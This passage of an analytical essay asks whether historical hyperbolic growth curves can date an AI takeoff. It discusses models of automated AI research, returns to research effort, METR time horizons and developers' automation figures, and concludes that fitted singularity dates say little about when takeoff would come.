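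The reply also fails to give t* a meaning. Genes, language and printing are supposed to lie on the same hyperbola, so the trend continued through the earlier changes of carrier, which happened long before t*. If the change to machines is like those, the trend should continue through it too, and the curve still reaches an impossible infinity a few years later. If the change to machines ends the trend, it is unlike the earlier changes, and they can't serve as precedents. AI may well be the next carrier, but the hyperbola gives no more reason to expect it in 2027 or 2029 than it gave to expect printing in the fifteenth century.

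## What the readings imply for forecasts of AI takeoff

There are two arguments for a fast AI takeoff based on the history of growth. The date argument is that machine intelligence will arrive, or speed up sharply, at about the singularity date of a historical curve. The mechanism argument, which doesn't use the date, is that AI could restore the loop in Kremer's account, in which more people have more ideas and more ideas support more people. That loop broke when people began having fewer children as they got richer. With AI, an economy could spend extra output on more AI systems that do research, and their ideas would raise output again.

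Both arguments cite the same population data, so it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

### Why the date doesn't carry over to AI

The date argument is appealing partly because of a coincidence between the milestone curves, which give 2027 and 2029, and Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in about 2029. People have predicted the technological singularity for so many different years that almost any date would match somebody's forecast. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists several of these predictions. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought it would probably come in the twentieth century. Vinge expected machines to surpass people between 2005 and 2030, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once gave 2021.

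There is also a mathematical reason why the date doesn't carry over. Suppose AI restores the loop in 2035, when world output is growing at 3.7 percent a year, and the new loop is exactly as strong as the old one was in Roodman's estimate. The time left until the divergence is then 1/(0.55 × 0.037), or about 49 years, which gives 2084. If AI restores the loop in 2045 instead, at the same growth rate, the divergence comes in 2094. Neither calculation uses Roodman's original date of 2047. The new date depends on when the loop closes and how strong it is, and we can't infer either from a curve fitted to the past.

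### Replacing people in the loop

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the fullest early case for the mechanism argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times its recent rate.

His explanation of the past acceleration adds capital to Kremer's loop. With a given technology, twice as many workers with twice as much equipment produce about twice as much. If the extra output also pays for better technology, output more than doubles, and the next doubling comes sooner. Once higher output no longer led to more people, growth in the richest economies settled at a steady rate. If AI could replace human workers in nearly all tasks, the models that explain the past acceleration would predict that growth would accelerate again. Davidson concluded that explosive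 growth this century is plausible but far from certain.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, had questioned the historical evidence a year earlier in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He examined the data behind the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy, and found that most premodern estimates are close to guesswork. The data clearly show that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a single large jump is as consistent with a few separate growth modes, like Hanson's, as with a smooth hyperbola.

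One reply is that even rough figures show growth accelerating long before industrialization. The growth rate in Kremer's data rises about twelvefold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and only very large errors could remove a change of that size. That is fair, but both rates come from the early estimates that Garfinkel distrusts.

The mechanism argument depends little on the historical data. If the hyperbolic trend turned out to be an artefact of bad estimates, we would lose an example of a feedback loop running for thousands of years. We would still have to ask whether AI systems that do research and build better successors would speed up progress, and we can study that using data on AI research itself. Even perfect historical population figures couldn't show that a machine can do a researcher's job.

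### How strong the new loop would have to be

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI research alone. Their group includes academics as well as OpenAI and Anthropic staff. They focus on software because developers can use an improved AI system almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to build.

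A population of AI researchers could grow much faster than a human one. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts of up to eight hours at research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, although the true number could be ten times smaller or larger. This assumes that AI systems as good as top human experts will cost no more to run than today's. If efficiency also kept improving at its current pace, this workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

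Whether a growing workforce speeds up progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β. If r is above 1, progress speeds itself up, and if r is below 1, it fades.

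Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average their results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, and find that progress becomes ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

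This forecast depends heavily on r. The following table uses the same equation and starting pace, keeps β at 1.01 and varies r.

| r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.07 | about 7 years | about 100 trillion-fold |
| 1.2 | about 2.6 years | about 90,000-fold |
| 1.39 | about 1.4 years | about 370-fold |
| 1.9 | about 9 months | about 13-fold |

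The last column matters because r can't stay above 1 forever. Software will eventually approach the best that the hardware allows, and nobody knows how far away that limit is. It's easy to believe that software could improve 13-fold before then, but not 100 trillion-fold. So if r is only slightly above 1, the model has a singularity, but software would probably reach its limits long before progress became ten times faster.

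The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The 90 percent ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress fades. Developers bought more computing power every year of the period studied, and some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from that extra computing power, which would make the estimates too high. But the estimates also leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

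The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 2.6-fold, whereas Ord describes λ as at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If we keep r at 1.39 but lower λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

### What the models do with their own infinity

When r is above 1, this equation reaches infinity in a finite time, about 19 months from the start with the central values. Chan and colleagues write in their supplement that such models "break down in the limit", because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year.

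However, the 17-month forecast comes from very near that limit. On this curve, the pace of progress is inversely proportional to the time left until the singularity, so it reaches ten times its starting value when a tenth of the time remains. By then software quality would be doubling about every two weeks. A large training run can currently take three months or more. From the third doubling onwards, each doubling would take less time than one such run, so developers would have to make most improvements without training new models from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention improving the same model repeatedly and making training more efficient, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

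We can estimate how much this matters from Li and colleagues' version of the equation with delayed feedback. With a three-month delay and steady exponential progress beforehand, progress is only about two and a half times faster after 18 months. It becomes ten times faster after roughly three years, when software would have improved about 100 million-fold. So a delay that doesn't change r can double the length of the takeoff, or prevent the tenfold speed-up if software reaches its limits first.

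#### Ord's phases

Ord describes a possible alternative to divergence. At first, people do all the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the generation time falls from human towards machine timescales, and growth is super-exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, AI approaches an upper limit and the curve levels off like a logistic curve.

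For example, suppose that each round of improvement doubles software quality, starting with the 4.5-month doubling above, but no round can take less than a month. The first six doublings take about 15 months and follow the original curve. After that, quality doubles every month, so progress is never more than 4.5 times faster than at the start. If software can improve only about a million-fold, growth slows and ends a little over a year after the sixth doubling.

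An analyst who fitted a curve during the super-exponential phase would get a singularity date of about month 19. That phase actually ends at about month 15, and the slowdown comes more than a year later. The singularity date is a reasonable guide to when the super-exponential phase ends, but not to when AI stops improving.

The minimum time for a round of improvement depends on which improvements matter. Ord estimates that a round takes seconds for the software tools around a model, months for the model's training, and decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines. The upper limit on AI's intelligence might also be well short of what is physically possible, because the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a lack of data on some subjects could stall progress.

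Takeoff could still be fast under these readings. If AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, growth would have the same shape as before, but society would face a decade of progress every year.

#### The time available to respond

A model can help people decide when to act even without a reliable date for the divergence. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes twelve months to prepare and must have a 95 percent chance of being ready before the divergence. If each idea doubles software quality, preparation has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Their illustration starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so in that model it is already too late to begin preparing.

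In the model, developers can partly choose how strong the loop is, a choice that a curve fitted to past data does not include. If they move a constant share of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety, they only postpone the singularity. If the share rises with AI's abilities, to 47 percent at ten times today's level and 85 percent at a thousand times, growth becomes exponential and the singularity disappears.

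### Whether AI researchers can stand in for people

The equation with λ and β assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that enough first-year computer science students would then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His alternative divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. AI can do some share of them, and people have to do the rest. If people remain necessary for a share s of the tasks, total research can't exceed

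L × s^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. At his baseline of σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour multiplies research at most about 6-fold when people are needed for half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when they are needed for a tenth. If tasks can't make up for one another at all (σ = 0), the second figure is only tenfold.

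An intelligence explosion therefore needs two kinds of progress. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, which Tadepalli calls capability. It must also do more research with the same computers, which he calls efficiency. He compares efficiency to population growth, because it increases the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run. Without efficiency gains, those researchers are spread more thinly as AI takes over more tasks. The feedback is the same as in Kremer's loop, with efficiency in place of the birth rate.

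He measures each kind of progress by how many times it doubles when research effort doubles. Both numbers have to be above 1.

The result for efficiency is 1.07. The amount of AI work a given computer can do has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading developers about 2.4-fold. The result for capability is 3.45, but it relies on more assumptions. Tadepalli looks at how long people take to do 96 software and research tasks, and at how quickly AI has advanced to longer ones. He infers that each time the length of task AI can manage doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work that still requires people. This holds only if the lengths of real research tasks are distributed like those of the 96 tasks.

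When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and this result is more reliable. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest progress had one. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so we would learn more about takeoff by measuring it better than by fitting historical population more exactly.

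His model leaves out any delay in the feedback, so lasting acceleration always ends in a singularity. It also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

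### Whether measured AI progress is diverging

The mechanism argument is about what would happen after AI takes over most research. Whether AI progress already looks like a curve heading for infinity is a separate question.

#### The METR time horizon

METR, an evaluation organisation, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the system completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli quotes METR's doubling times for this horizon as 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days when the data start in 2023. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time at about three months since 2024. If the horizon grows hyperbolically, its doubling time falls linearly to zero at the singularity date, so we can calculate a date from these figures.

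The three periods are centred on roughly mid-2022, mid-2024 and the start of 2025. A line through the first two doubling times reaches zero in mid-2028. A line through the first and last reaches zero in early 2027, and a line through the last two reaches zero in early 2026, which has already passed. As with the population curve, the date depends on which data we use.

The same figures would fit a single switch, in about 2024, from a slower exponential to a faster one. Chan and colleagues use a constant doubling time, which involves no singularity, when they extend the trend to suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

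There are also reasons to doubt that the feedback loop caused the acceleration. AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, so the horizon was speeding up before AI wrote much of the code there. Tadepalli also cites an estimate that software accounts for only 46 percent of the horizon's growth and more computing power accounts for the rest. With software progress alone, a doubling that took 131 days would have taken about 285.

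METR's measurements can't settle the question soon either. Its tasks take people at most 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR says it can't use them to estimate longer horizons.

Even an AI system with an infinite horizon could have limited abilities. Suppose a system has a constant chance of failing in each hour of a task, measured in human working time. If the chance is 5 percent, its horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is about 14 hours. At 1 percent the horizon is 69 hours, and at 0.1 percent it is about 690. The horizon becomes infinite when the chance of failure reaches zero, so this is a coordinate singularity, like the one in the time between failures. Ord points out that a system with perfect reliability on these tasks might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

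This affects how we should read the AI Futures Model, a takeoff forecast by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The model allows for super-exponential growth in time horizons, with each doubling easier than the last. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. An infinite time horizon is possible, since it means only that AI could complete tasks of any length. But it doesn't determine how fast AI research would go afterwards, and a model needs something like r to forecast that.

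#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score has risen by about the same amount each year since 2024. It is roughly logarithmic, like a chess rating, so a steady gain means that the odds of solving a given problem grow exponentially.

The index's steady gain counts against a singularity in the next few years. If a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm, and if the quantity grows hyperbolically, the slope of its logarithm is inversely proportional to the time left. If the index were heading for infinity at the start of 2029, its yearly gain would have roughly doubled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, as the time left fell from four years to two. A steady gain is compatible with a singularity that is decades away, but also with ordinary exponential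 growth.

#### Developers' reports on automated research

Under the mechanism argument, AI will take over research before progress speeds up greatly, so the degree of automation is a more direct early sign of the speedup. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI's share of approved code rose to over 80 percent by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

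These increases are large, but a share can't exceed 100 percent, and the effect on research depends on the tasks people still have to do. If we treat the 26 percent as fully automated tasks, Tadepalli's formula implies that even unlimited AI labour could multiply research only about 2.2-fold. Going from 90 to 99 percent would raise that limit far more than going from 1 to 26 percent did.

OpenAI reports that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August. Li and colleagues point out that this figure measures activity rather than effective research, and that OpenAI itself mentions the influence of more computing power. As an example of how output can overstate progress, they note that OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

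Tom Cunningham and his co-authors ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without additional people or computing power. Chan and colleagues cite it for their judgement that productivity gains have not yet reached that threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. If so, any acceleration measured so far came mainly from something other than a self-sustaining loop, so extrapolating it can't show how such a loop would behave.

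#### A forecast of levelling off

Unlike those who see a divergence, Jin and colleagues conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They model the history of AI as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm since the 1950s. When they fitted this model to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems, they found that the current wave's growth peaked in about 2024. They expect the wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough.

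However, counts of systems and papers are a poor measure of what AI can do. Developers could release fewer systems each year while making each one far better than the last. The data also end in 2023, before the supposed turning point, and data from before a logistic curve's turning point give little indication of its ceiling. Since every term in the formula levels off, the fit would have predicted an eventual plateau whatever the data looked like.

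Jin and colleagues also find that a logistic curve fits the number of papers on large language models better than an exponential. They treat the exponential as the singularity hypothesis's prediction, but exponential growth has no singularity. Their formula depends only on time, so it can't represent AI speeding up AI research. Their forecast may still be right if that effect proves too weak and no new approach replaces deep learning.

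### Comparing the readings

The mechanism argument would be much less plausible if AI did nearly all AI research and progress still didn't speed up, or if better estimates put r clearly below 1. It doesn't depend on what happens in 2027 or 2029. The table compares what the four readings of a historical singularity date could contribute to the argument.

| Reading of the date | What it implies for takeoff | What it adds to the mechanism argument | What would show it wrong |
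| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of the model | Nothing about whether or when takeoff happens | A reason to look for the first limit a loop will meet, such as the length of a training run | A quantity that really does become infinite, as the time between failures could |
| Crisis or change of regime | An upheaval near t*, which could be a takeoff or could prevent one | Nothing, unless someone finds a growing strain and measures it | t* passing with no abrupt change |
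| Slowdown | No fast takeoff while the number of human researchers limits progress | An explanation of why the old loop stopped accelerating | A lasting acceleration of research without more people |
| New mode of evolution | A fast takeoff close to t* | A precedent for large jumps in growth, but not a date | t* passing without a new mode, or AI doing nearly all research without faster growth |
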